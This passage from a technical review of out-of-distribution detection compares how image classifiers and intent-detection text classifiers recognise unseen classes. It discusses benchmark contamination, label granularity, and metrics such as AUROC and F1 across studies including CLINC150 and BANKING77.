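In a made-up example, each photograph is described by muzzle length, ear shape and background brightness. Dogs are centred at (2, 0, 1) and cats at (−2, 0, 1). These centres differ only in muzzle length, so a classifier gives a new breed with unusual ears, centred at (2, 3, 1), the same outputs as a typical dog. If two breeds, centred at (2, 3, 1) and (2, −3, 1), replace the single dog class, the centres also differ in ear shape. A new breed at (2, 0, 1) then falls between the two known breeds, and the classifier splits its confidence between them. Background brightness still has no effect.

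A shift inside $\mathcal{S}$ is necessary for detection from the classifier's outputs but does not guarantee it. For nonlinear models, Long and colleagues define $\mathcal{S}$ as the input variables that affect the correct label. They bound how strongly a trained model $f$ can still respond to a covariate variable $c$ within a region of inputs:

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right| \le \frac{4\epsilon}{p_m\, P\, k\,(b-a)^2}$$

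Here $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the training loss, $P$ is the share of training data in the region, $p_m$ is the lowest density of $c$ there, $b-a$ is the range of $c$, and $k$ is a constant that relates the loss to the model's error. As the loss approaches zero, so does the response. But the bound is loose where training data are sparse and doesn't apply where there are none, so it gives no reason to expect a classifier trained on photographs to ignore the unfamiliar features of a pencil drawing. The proof also assumes that the input variables are independent, and Long and colleagues present it as a conceptual extension of the linear case, not a full account of deep networks.

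Their experiments test the idea by changing the labels. They selected 100 dog breeds from ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 in two ways. One network had a single "dog" label for all 100 breeds, plus 99 non-dog classes. The other had a separate label for each breed and was trained only on dogs. The table gives the AUROC for detecting 26 unseen breeds and 20 unseen non-dog classes.

| Detector | Unseen breeds: one "dog" label | Unseen breeds: breed labels | Non-dogs: one "dog" label | Non-dogs: breed labels |
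|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.4 | 74.0 | 81.1 | 95.2 |
| Energy | 52.2 | 76.2 | 80.7 | 97.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 50.3 | 75.4 | 74.7 | 98.0 |

With a single "dog" label, none of the 15 methods exceeded 53% on unseen breeds. Other random splits of the breeds gave nearly the same results.

The breed classifier was also better at rejecting non-dogs. Long and colleagues attribute this to the lack of breed information in pictures of other things, such as an ice cream, and use the same explanation for why detectors do so well on far-OOD benchmarks. Part of the difference may arise simply because the breed classifier's known data contained only dogs, which makes any other object stand out more.

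A second experiment used DomainNet, where each image has an object label and a style label, such as painting or clip art. Long and colleagues trained one network to name the object and another to name the style, using the same known images. On unseen objects, MSP had an AUROC of 75.1% with the object classifier and 51.4% with the style classifier. When clip art was the unseen style, the style classifier did better, with 84.5% against 53.0% for the object classifier.

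The object classifier detected a bigger change of style, with an AUROC of 80.4% on rough line sketches. But it labelled only 14.5% of the sketched objects correctly, compared with 61.7% of the clip art. This supports the earlier guess that a classifier is less likely to flag a new style if it can still label objects in that style correctly.

### What the separability probe measures

To check existing benchmarks, Long and colleagues freeze an ImageNet classifier and train a linear probe on its feature vectors to separate known images from half of an OOD dataset. The probe's AUROC estimates how well a detector could separate the two groups if it used the right direction in feature space. Li and colleagues' "oracle" works in much the same way.

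| Test set | Contents | Probe | Best of ten detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | new classes | 96.8 | 77.2 |
| NINCO | new classes | 93.6 | 85.2 |
| Textures | new classes | 99.3 | 97.5 |
| iNaturalist | new classes | 99.8 | 97.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | known classes, new photographs | 66.5 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet-R | known classes, other styles | 96.4 | 88.5 |
| ImageNet-C | known classes, corrupted | 98.7 | 86.2 |

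Long and colleagues conclude that iNaturalist and Textures are too easy for comparing strong detectors, and that SSB-hard deserves more research because detectors perform so much worse on it than the probe does. The only set with low separability is ImageNet-V2, which consists of ordinary photographs of known classes that a detector should accept. Every new-class set in the table is therefore detectable for this network. The undetectable cases come from the experiments where the training labels were coarser than the difference that defined the new class.

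Probably not all of the 19.6-point shortfall on SSB-hard can be recovered. The probe was trained on images from the same classes and the same source as its test images, and Lee and Kang found that rules fitted this way lose most of their advantage on datasets they haven't seen. The probe also separates ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C from ordinary photographs almost perfectly, although both show known classes, so high separability is not evidence that an input belongs to a new class.

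Long and colleagues recommend that benchmarks draw their OOD inputs from shifts inside the Semantic Difference Space. By this standard, an unseen dog breed is a fair test for an ImageNet classifier, which learned many breeds, but not for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The restriction is reasonable for comparing scoring functions on one network, but if it defined novelty, the worst failures would not count as failures. The network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks could hardly tell dogs from cats, but a dog is still a new class for its user, who needs to know that the system will miss it.

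### Detectors trained without labels

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) argue in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that a detector trained without labels is still limited in what it can distinguish, just as a classifier is limited by its labels, because every training method has an objective that determines what information the network keeps.

They rely on the information bottleneck, the idea that training leads a network to keep what its objective needs and compress away the rest. Write $I(a;b)$ for the mutual information between two variables, which is zero if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Suppose an image $x$ consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that the training objective $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$. The network learns a representation $z$ by minimising

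$$\mathcal{L} = I(x_1 x_2; z) - \beta\, I(z; y_1)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the objective counts against compression. Any information about $x_2$ raises the first term without helping the second, so the best representation has $I(x_2; z) = 0$. If the labels $y_2$ depend only on $x_2$, then $I(y_2; z) = 0$ too, and no score computed from $z$ can separate known labels from new ones. Choosing the training images by label doesn't help either, because selecting on $x_2$ reveals nothing about $x_1$. Yang, Yu and Desell call this label blindness.

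In photographs of faces, $x_1$ could be the person's identity and $x_2$ the expression. A network might learn to match distorted copies of the same photograph using identity alone. It would then represent an angry and a happy picture of the same person similarly, so if the training data contained no angry faces, the angry picture would still look familiar.

Real features are rarely fully independent, so Yang, Yu and Desell also use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for predicting a label from limited information. With seven equally common expressions, a representation with no information about expression gives the wrong label at least 86% of the time, the same as guessing. With one bit of information, the minimum is about 34%. These limits apply to naming the expression, not to detecting a new one, but they show that a little information is not enough.

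"Adjacent" OOD detection is a proposed test for label blindness. It randomly assigns a quarter of a dataset's classes to the OOD set and trains on the rest, and repeats this with three splits. Open-set recognition uses the same kind of split, so the new part is mainly applying it to detectors trained without labels and to data where known and new images overlap heavily. One of the three datasets contains facial expressions, so a new expression can appear on a face that the network saw in training. The other two contain 196 car models and 101 kinds of food.

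| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, classifier trained on the labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| Matching distorted copies, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Predicting rotation, nearest-neighbour distance | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Filling in masked parts with a diffusion model | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN (a detector built on CLIP), MSP | 58.7 | 76.5 | 80.5 |

The three methods without labels perform close to chance on faces and cars. CLIPN was not trained on these datasets, but its pretraining captions often name the make and model of a car. Captions with the word "angry" may accompany a picture of a fist, which could explain why CLIPN does badly on faces. With another scoring rule, CLIPN reached 84.9% on food but 44.2% on faces.

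Labels don't solve the problem entirely. Even with a classifier trained on the expressions, MSP's FPR@95 on faces was 88.2%. Unlabelled methods don't always fail, either. The copy-matching method did decently on held-out CIFAR classes, which look less alike than facial expressions do, because the features it learned for matching copies happened to separate those classes too.

Yang, Yu and Desell accept unlabelled detection when missing a subtle novelty does no harm, as in a system that only has to tell disease from health. They also accept it when new classes that closely resemble known ones are very unlikely, as with a collection of Second World War aircraft. A collection of today's diseases doesn't meet this second condition, because it can't include future diseases.

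### Known classes hidden in the test sets

Benchmark designers also have to decide what counts as a new class, and they often include known classes in test sets meant to contain only new ones. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of the main OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K. It counted an image as known if any of the 1,000 classes appeared in it, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

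| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard (SSB-hard) | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors affect whole categories. Places includes "hayfield", although "hay" is an ImageNet class, and the largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly overlaps with ImageNet's "mushroom". Other errors affect single images, such as a "striped" texture image that shows a zebra, or a table knife photographed next to a plate.

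Some images labelled as new also contain a known object, and a detector that correctly accepts them is marked wrong. On the Species dataset, even a perfect detector would appear to accept more than half of the new images. For one strong detector, over 85% of the images it was marked wrong for accepting contained a known object. This scoring penalises better models more. In one example, a Vision Transformer confidently recognised the oranges behind a flying fox and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 mistook the same scene for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was too low to accept the image, which counted as a correct rejection.

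Removing the images with known objects from the test sets improved the detectors' scores by different amounts, which changed how they compared. On Species, the share of images wrongly accepted fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points.

The contamination also explains part of OpenOOD's gap between near and far shifts. SSB-hard, which makes up half of the near group for ImageNet, contains known classes that a detector should accept, while iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, in the far group, are almost clean. But a gap remains on clean images. In tests by Long and colleagues, the best detector scored 85.2% on NINCO, which has no known classes, and between 93.8% and 97.9% on the three far sets.

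The effect on the Semantic Shift Benchmark goes the other way. If a share $p$ of a test set shows known classes, the measured AUROC is a weighted average,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-p)\,A + p\,C$$

where $A$ is the AUROC on truly new images and $C$ the AUROC on the hidden known ones. Wang and colleagues measured 80.28% for the maximum logit on the easy split and 75.05% on the hard split. If $C$ were 70% on both, $A$ would be about 92% on the easy split and 79% on the hard one, a gap of 13 points instead of 5. The value of $C$ is a guess, and the shares come from small samples. Still, contamination can't easily explain why the hard split is harder, because the easy split contains more of it.

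Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO by inspecting every image themselves, and deciding what counted as new took a lot of judgment. ImageNet's orangutan class lists several names, one of which, *Pongo pygmaeus*, covers only the Bornean species. They ruled that a Sumatran orangutan cannot count as new because it fits at least one of the other names. A northern elephant seal can count as new because, unlike the sea lions in ImageNet's list, it has no external ears. The "police dog" category from the larger ImageNet is neither a parent nor a child of any of the breeds, but most of its photographs show German shepherds.

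NINCO excludes any image whose status was ambiguous. This makes it a fairer test of detectors but also removes the borderline cases that a deployed system will encounter. Such cases can be common, as Rozumnyi and colleagues' annotators found with ImageNet's own photographs. Manually checked sets are now in regular use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes NINCO alongside ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

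### Reassigning classes by similarity

The labels of two datasets can also differ without either being wrong. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) considers a scene classifier trained on Places365 and tested on ImageNet. The classifier might label a photograph "bedroom" when its ImageNet label is "bed". Most users would accept that answer, but a benchmark that treats every ImageNet class as new would count it as an error.

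They therefore reassigned individual classes. One version counts an ImageNet class as known if it is similar enough to a scene class, based on the average of three measures of similarity in the WordNet tree. Varying the threshold gave 56, 90 or 140 known ImageNet classes. In another version, people decided by hand, which gave 356. The manual version also includes images from SUN397, another scene dataset.

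The table gives the AUROC of three detectors on the same ResNet-50. OODL trains a separate one-class model on features from an earlier layer.

| What counts as new | MSP | Maximum logit | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 94.79 | 99.02 | 99.81 |
| All ImageNet classes except 32 shared with Places365 | 64.40 | 69.79 | 71.30 |
| WordNet, 56 ImageNet classes known | 63.99 | 68.91 | 70.93 |
| WordNet, 140 ImageNet classes known | 62.28 | 66.29 | 69.54 |
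| Manual assignment | 69.56 | 75.87 | 67.49 |

OODL has the highest AUROC in the first four rows and the lowest in the last. The maximum logit's AUROC rises by almost ten points between the last two rows, although the network and the score are the same. Changing the WordNet threshold affects the results much less than replacing WordNet with human judgment.

The manual assignment isn't necessarily more accurate. Recalcati and colleagues suspect that some of its labels match the network's own biases, so that some of its mistakes are scored as correct. For example, the classifier often assigned pets to "veterinarian's office", whatever the background. The added SUN397 images may also explain part of the change, and the study used only one network and one set of known classes. Even a careful assignment of whole classes can fail, because a photograph of a bed may show a bedroom or a shop.

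### Is there a boundary without a task?

A task-free definition would let one detector serve every user, including those who can't predict which differences will matter. But each attempt described here depends on a choice someone made for a purpose. The Semantic Difference Space depends on the training labels, WordNet similarity on an editor's categories and a threshold, and a detector trained without labels on its training objective.

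Yang, Yu and Desell also cite an earlier theorem that, whenever a representation discards information about an image, some label exists that it can't predict but a fuller representation could. A very large pretrained model weakens this objection in practice, since it may keep nearly every distinction that people care about. Such a model still wouldn't settle whether the beagle is new. The theorem limits which differences a detector can find, but whether it should report the beagle as new depends only on the user's purpose.

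Whoever sets the task should therefore define the boundary of each class, not just list the class names. The definition should cover subclasses, hybrids, objects in the background and names with more than one meaning, as Bitterwolf and colleagues' rules do. It should also determine how finely to label the training data. Long and colleagues' results suggest labelling at least as finely as the differences the detector has to notice, then merging the labels in the output if users only need to see "dog". Finer labels make detection possible but not reliable, since even with breed labels their detectors reached only about 75% on unseen breeds.

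Fine labels cost money, and nobody can supply them for categories that don't exist yet, such as a future disease. An operator without them can use the finest categories experts currently agree on and send borderline cases to a person. Operators of text systems also have to decide how fine the categories should be, as when a bank chooses whether a lost card and a stolen card are one kind of request or two.

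## How does the problem appear in text classifiers?

A bank that builds an assistant for typed messages must draw these class boundaries before any training. The assistant uses intent detection, which sorts each message into one of a fixed list of intents, which are the actions the system can carry out. For example, the list might be "check balance", "transfer money" and "report lost card".

| Message | Correct answer | Kind of input |
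|---|---|---|
| "how much is in my savings" | check balance | known |
| "add my daughter to my account" | none of these | near-OOD |
| "will it rain tomorrow" | none of these | far-OOD |

The last two messages are out-of-scope queries because they match none of the supported intents. The second of these is more dangerous because it shares its vocabulary and topic with the supported requests, so the classifier may label it "transfer money" and start an action the customer never asked for.

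### Supported accuracy and out-of-scope recall

The standard test is CLINC150, which Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. Crowd workers wrote 22,500 short queries for 150 intents in ten domains, such as banking, travel and cooking, and another 1,200 that fit none of the intents, such as "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". Some of these out-of-scope queries came from workers who misjudged a supported intent, and others from prompts on topics found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the queries from prompts meant to produce out-of-scope queries were out of scope.

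Larson and colleagues compared three ways of rejecting out-of-scope queries. A classifier can learn "out of scope" as a 151st class from example queries, it can reject queries when its top probability falls below a threshold (the MSP baseline), or a separate classifier can first decide whether the query is in scope. The table shows the results for BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, and for Rasa, a platform for building assistants.

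| Classifier and method | Supported queries labelled correctly | Out-of-scope queries caught |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, extra class, 100 out-of-scope examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, extra class, 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| BERT, threshold on top probability | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, separate first stage, 250 examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Rasa, extra class, 250 examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |

Rasa's 66.0% is the best recall (the share of out-of-scope queries caught) in the study. Larson and colleagues chose recall because accepting an out-of-scope query gives the user a completely wrong response, whereas flagging a supported one only prompts the user to try again.

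The gap between 96% and 52% makes the detector look worse than it is, because the first figure is accuracy on supported queries and the second is recall on out-of-scope queries. BERT with a threshold labels 96.2% of supported queries correctly, so it can flag at most 3.8% of them. Under the equal-spread model from the first section, a detector that flags 3.8% of known inputs and 52.3% of new ones has an AUROC of about 90%, and one with fewer false flags has a higher AUROC. The threshold was strict, and a looser one would have caught more out-of-scope queries but also raised more false alarms. Thresholds were also sensitive to the amount of training data. When Larson and colleagues halved the number of training queries per intent, Rasa's recall with a threshold fell from 31.2% to 1.0%.

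### Unsupported requests from the same domain

Most of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries are far-OOD for a banking assistant. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of them and found that four were related to banking and none to credit cards. Larson and colleagues say the same queries are often similar in topic to the supported ones, which may be true for an assistant that covers ten domains.

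Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues measured the near case by holding out intents from the same domain as the supported ones. From BANKING77, a collection of customer queries sorted into 77 fine-grained banking intents, they randomly held out 27, including "lost or stolen card" and "exchange rate", and kept the other 50 as supported. From CLINC150 they took the banking and credit-card domains, with 15 intents each, and deliberately held out five in each that resembled the remaining ten. For example, they held out "bill due" but kept "bill balance". CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries served as the far group.

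They fine-tuned five pretrained models on a few examples of each supported intent and rejected queries with low softmax confidence. The table gives the results for RoBERTa fine-tuned on ten examples per intent. RoBERTa is a successor to BERT and was generally the best of the five.

| Supported intents | Supported queries correct: same-domain test | Supported queries correct: other-domain test | Unsupported caught: same domain | Unsupported caught: other domains |
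|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, 10 banking intents | 76.6% | 89.2% | 86.4% | 95.6% |
| CLINC150, 10 credit-card intents | 81.0% | 87.5% | 83.9% | 94.6% |
| BANKING77, 50 intents | 59.7% | 70.3% | 79.1% | 94.0% |

Supported accuracy differs between the two tests because the researchers tuned the threshold separately for each, to maximise the sum of accuracy and recall. Recall alone can therefore mislead. With five examples per intent on BANKING77, BERT caught 90.9% of unsupported same-domain queries but labelled only 25.4% of supported queries correctly, because it rejected most of them. The clearest comparison is RoBERTa with five examples per intent on CLINC150's banking domain, where supported accuracy was 83.8% in both tests. It caught 97.0% of unsupported queries from other domains and 78.4% of those from the same domain.

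Precision, the share of flagged queries that really are unsupported, is 72.7% on the same-domain test in the table's first row and 95.4% on the other-domain test. Part of the difference arises because the first test has 350 unsupported queries and the second has 1,000, each alongside 500 supported ones. The counts imply that RoBERTa wrongly flagged about 23% of supported queries in the first test and 9% in the second. Under the equal-spread model, these operating points correspond to AUROCs of about 90% and 98%. The near group is clearly harder, but both AUROCs are higher than most near-OOD results for images.

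Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues suspected that the classifiers matched keywords, since "bill due" and "bill balance" queries both contain "bill", "pay" and "need". When they replaced the five most common shared words of each confusable pair with blanks, RoBERTa still misclassified most of the pairs. In one masked query, the only words left were "i", "to", "what day" and "my water", and RoBERTa labelled it "bill balance" with 84% confidence. Removing "bill" doesn't remove the topic, because "water" alone may suggest a utility bill. "Bill balance" is also one of the few intents about bills among the ten supported.

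More training data didn't help either. When RoBERTa was trained on all the available examples instead of five per intent, its confidence on the held-out banking queries rose.

### Background shift and semantic shift

Text researchers often call covariate shift "background shift". For example, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews might receive restaurant reviews. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) sorts 14 pairs of English datasets by semantic and background shift and compares two families of detector. One uses the classifier's softmax confidence. The other trains a language model on the known text and flags text to which the model assigns low probability.

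The usual measure of improbability is perplexity. If the language model gives the $i$-th of $n$ words the probability $p_i$, based on the words before it,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Suppose a language model gives the words of "check my account balance" probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so the perplexity is 5.6. If a customer types "acct" for "account" and the model gives it a probability of 0.0002, the perplexity rises to 32, although the request hasn't changed. An unsupported request such as "close my savings account" uses words that are common in banking messages, so its perplexity may be as low as a supported request's.

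The results follow the same pattern. Perplexity did consistently better on background shift, and softmax confidence did better on semantic shift. Neither did well on challenge data, which are examples written to expose a classifier's weaknesses. Perplexity's sensitivity to background shift is partly a drawback for the bank, because a customer who writes "acct" should still get an answer. The bank could instead use perplexity to monitor the whole stream of messages.

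### Detection with and without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on the known classes also has opposite effects on near and far inputs. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) measured how far the feature vector of each new text lay from those of the known texts, first using pretrained RoBERTa and then after fine-tuning it to classify the known texts. The table gives the AUROC for nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance.

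| Known text | New text | Nearest neighbour: untuned | Nearest neighbour: fine-tuned | Mahalanobis: untuned | Mahalanobis: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from 20 discussion groups | Sentence pairs for a logic task | 100.0 | 92.2 | 100.0 | 94.5 |
| Posts from 20 discussion groups | Film reviews | 98.8 | 95.1 | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Film reviews (SST-2) | 96.7 | 86.5 | 99.6 | 89.3 |
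| Some news categories | Other news categories | 81.6 | 92.5 | 55.0 | 87.7 |

Without fine-tuning, the detector recognises text from another source almost perfectly, but it does badly on new categories from the same news collection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of articles from known categories, the untuned Mahalanobis detector accepts 93.9% of those from new categories, which is hardly better than accepting 95% of all articles at random. Fine-tuning lowers that to 46.7%.

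Uppaal and colleagues explain the reversal by how the feature vectors are arranged. Pretraining puts all the news articles, including those from the held-out categories, into one tight cluster, with the average vectors of different categories only about 3 degrees apart. Other kinds of text lie outside this cluster. Fine-tuning moves the known categories about 89 degrees apart, which also separates them from the held-out ones. But text from another domain now tends to land in the gaps between the categories, closer to known data than before.

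They also tried a fine-tuning objective that pulls together examples of the same class. Its eight reported figures for the news test are identical to those for ordinary fine-tuning, probably because of a copying error, so it is unclear whether it helps on near inputs.

The third row shows a background shift, because both collections contain positive and negative film reviews. IMDB's reviews are whole texts and SST-2's are short extracts, so the untuned model may be separating them largely by length. Its AUROC of 99.6% would count against it under the full-spectrum standard.

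Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise. In one comparison, the AUROC on other-domain text was 95.5% after one pass through the training data and 91.9% after ten. Training only a final layer would preserve the pretrained features, but accuracy reached just 61% after 100 passes, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning after ten. An operator who can run two models could use an untuned copy to reject weather questions and the fine-tuned one to reject unsupported banking requests.

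### What happens when more intents are known

In most newer work on intent detection, researchers randomly choose 25%, 50% or 75% of a dataset's intents as known, train on those, and count the rest as unknown at test time. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) follow this protocol in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, where they train a classifier with one extra "unknown" class. The examples for that class are sentences from unrelated datasets and blends of feature vectors from two known intents.

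The share of unknown queries in the test differs greatly between the three settings, and this affects every summary figure. With 25% of CLINC150's intents known, and the 1,200 out-of-scope queries added, the test has 1,140 known queries and 4,560 unknown ones. A system that rejected every query would be right 80% of the time. In the comparison by Zhan and colleagues, the five earlier methods scored lower, between 64.4% and 76.5%, and the new method scored 88.4%.

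Researchers also report the F1 score on unknown queries, which combines precision and recall. If $TP$ is the number of unknown queries caught, $FP$ the number of known queries wrongly flagged and $FN$ the number of unknown queries missed,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 falls when unknown queries become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. BANKING77's test set has 40 queries for each of its 77 intents. The following results are for a detector that always catches 90% of unknown queries and wrongly flags 10% of known ones, when 19, 38 or 58 of the intents are known.

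| Known intents | Known queries | Unknown queries | F1 on unknown | F1 with 1,200 more unknown queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (25%) | 760 | 2,320 | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| 38 (50%) | 1,520 | 1,560 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| 58 (75%) | 2,320 | 760 | 81.6% | 89.2% |

The F1 score drops by 11.5 points between the first and last rows because the false flags triple while the number of unknown queries falls by two-thirds. Adding 1,200 queries from another dataset, as some researchers do, removes more than half of the drop. F1 scores on unknown queries are therefore comparable only between tests with the same mixture of queries. Recall at a fixed rate of false flags, or AUROC, would show whether the detector had changed.

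### Trained detectors in 2025 and 2026

In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) describe a detector of the same name. It passes each query through two fixed, pretrained sentence encoders. One is general-purpose, and the other has been adapted to unlabelled dialogue text. A small network of about 1.5 million parameters combines their outputs and predicts either a known intent or "unknown". The system also rejects a query if the top probability is below 0.7.

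Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, separate rejection from classification. A compact pretrained encoder turns each query into a vector, and a clustering algorithm splits each intent's training queries into two groups, since customers can phrase one intent in different ways. Each group has a centre and a radius $r = \mu + \lambda\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its queries' distances to the centre. A query's score is its smallest ratio of distance to radius over all groups, and the system rejects the query if the score exceeds 1. If the group with the smallest ratio has a radius of 2, the system accepts a query at distance 1.6, which scores 0.8, and rejects one at distance 2.6, which scores 1.3.

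The table gives both methods' F1 scores on BANKING77, with the score for known intents before the slash and the score for unknown queries after it. ADB, from 2021, learns one boundary around each intent.

| Intents known | ADB | DROID | Multi-cluster boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70.92 / 85.05 | 85.04 / 96.63 | 75.83 / 93.99 |
| 50% | 81.39 / 79.43 | 87.89 / 94.38 | 74.90 / 88.23 |
| 75% | 86.44 / 67.34 | 89.11 / 91.21 | 70.28 / 86.49 |

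When the share of known intents rises from 25% to 75%, the fixed detector loses 11.5 points from the change in mixture alone. Xu and colleagues' score on unknown queries falls by only 7.5 points over the same range, so the fall is not evidence of more semantic overlap between known and unknown intents, although they interpret it that way. Overlap probably does increase, because an unsupported request has more supported ones to resemble.

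DROID's lead over ADB is also hard to interpret. Rashwan and colleagues add CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries to every test set, so their unknown group on BANKING77 mixes near and far queries. Xu and colleagues describe BANKING77 as a single-domain dataset and mention no such addition. Yet 41 of the 42 BANKING77 figures that both papers report for seven older methods are identical, which suggests that at least one paper copied them from tests on different data from its own.

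The difference could greatly affect the scores. If ADB caught 70% of the 760 held-out banking queries at the 75% setting and wrongly flagged 288 of the 2,320 known ones, its F1 would be 67.3%, as in the table. If the test also included the 1,200 queries from CLINC150 and ADB caught 95% of them, its F1 would rise to 85.3%, and DROID's lead would shrink from 24 points to 6.

The second encoder's training may also help DROID. With 25% of BANKING77's intents known, F1 on known intents was 90.8% with the second encoder adapted to CLINC150's text and 65.6% without that adaptation. The added unknown queries also come from CLINC150, so the encoder may represent them unusually well.

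The multi-cluster method rejects some known requests along with the unknown ones. At the 75% setting, its F1 on known intents is 16 points below ADB's on BANKING77 and 23 points below on CLINC150. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers that run after the rejection step, which they say developers could replace. But those classifiers never receive the requests that the first step rejects. The radius for CLINC150 uses $\lambda = 0.5$, and if distances follow a bell curve, 31% of an intent group's own training queries lie outside it. Some of these will fall inside a neighbouring group's radius, but a better classifier can't recover the rest.

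### Asking a language model to recognise unsupported requests

A chat model needs no training for this task. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a list of supported intents and asked it to return the matching label or "unknown". On BANKING77, it caught 39% of unknown queries when 25% of intents were known, 22% when half were known and 16% when 75% were known. The best detectors trained for the task caught 85% to 93%. Recall doesn't depend on how common unknown queries are, so ChatGPT's decline reflects worse detection, whereas much of the fall in F1 comes from unknown queries becoming rarer.

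The researchers then added five example queries for each intent to the prompt and kept the number of unknown intents at 20. The table compares ChatGPT with UniNL, which fine-tunes a smaller language model on the full training data and scores queries by nearest-neighbour distance.

| Supported intents | Supported queries correct: ChatGPT | Supported queries correct: UniNL | Unsupported caught: ChatGPT | Unsupported caught: UniNL |
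|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.0% | 78.4% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 89.8% | 74.6% | 79.5% | 89.1% |
| 20 | 88.3% | 73.2% | 65.8% | 87.9% |
| 40 | 86.8% | 86.9% | 32.8% | 77.3% |

With five intents, ChatGPT rejects unsupported queries about as well as the trained model and classifies supported ones better. With 40, it classifies supported queries as well as the trained model but accepts two-thirds of the unsupported ones. Going from one example per intent to five, still with 40 intents, raised accuracy on supported queries from 76.5% to 86.8% but lowered recall on unsupported ones from 45.6% to 32.8%.

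Given only a list of 20 intents, GPT-4 labelled 87.5% of supported queries correctly, compared with 74.8% for ChatGPT, but it rejected just slightly more of the unsupported queries, 49.5% compared with 48.5%. When the researchers asked Llama 2 to give its reason before its answer, the share of unsupported queries it rejected fell from 49.5% to 42.0%.

Some of ChatGPT's errors resemble those of the trained classifiers. It labeled the question "Can you tell me if my topup has been cancelled?" as one about the charge for topping up by bank transfer, because that was the closest label available. In another test, ChatGPT was given all 150 CLINC150 intents and invented a label for about 8.5% of queries, such as "math" for a question about prime numbers. Wang, He and colleagues count these as task failures, but an operator could treat any label that isn't on the list as a rejection, which would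 be correct for the question about prime numbers.

OpenAI has replaced both of these 2023 model versions, so the recall figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. The test design is still useful, especially the way it increases the number of intents, because a short list makes any model look better than it would in a bank with 77 kinds of request.

Keeping a small classifier in the system also saves computation. Xu and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Zaera and colleagues that calls a fine-tuned language model only when a smaller classifier is uncertain. The system measures uncertainty by running the classifier several times with random parts switched off and comparing the answers. However, the large model never receives a query that the small one misclassifies with confidence. RoBERTa's 84% confidence in "bill balance" for the masked water query suggests that many unsupported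 banking requests would be misclassified this way.
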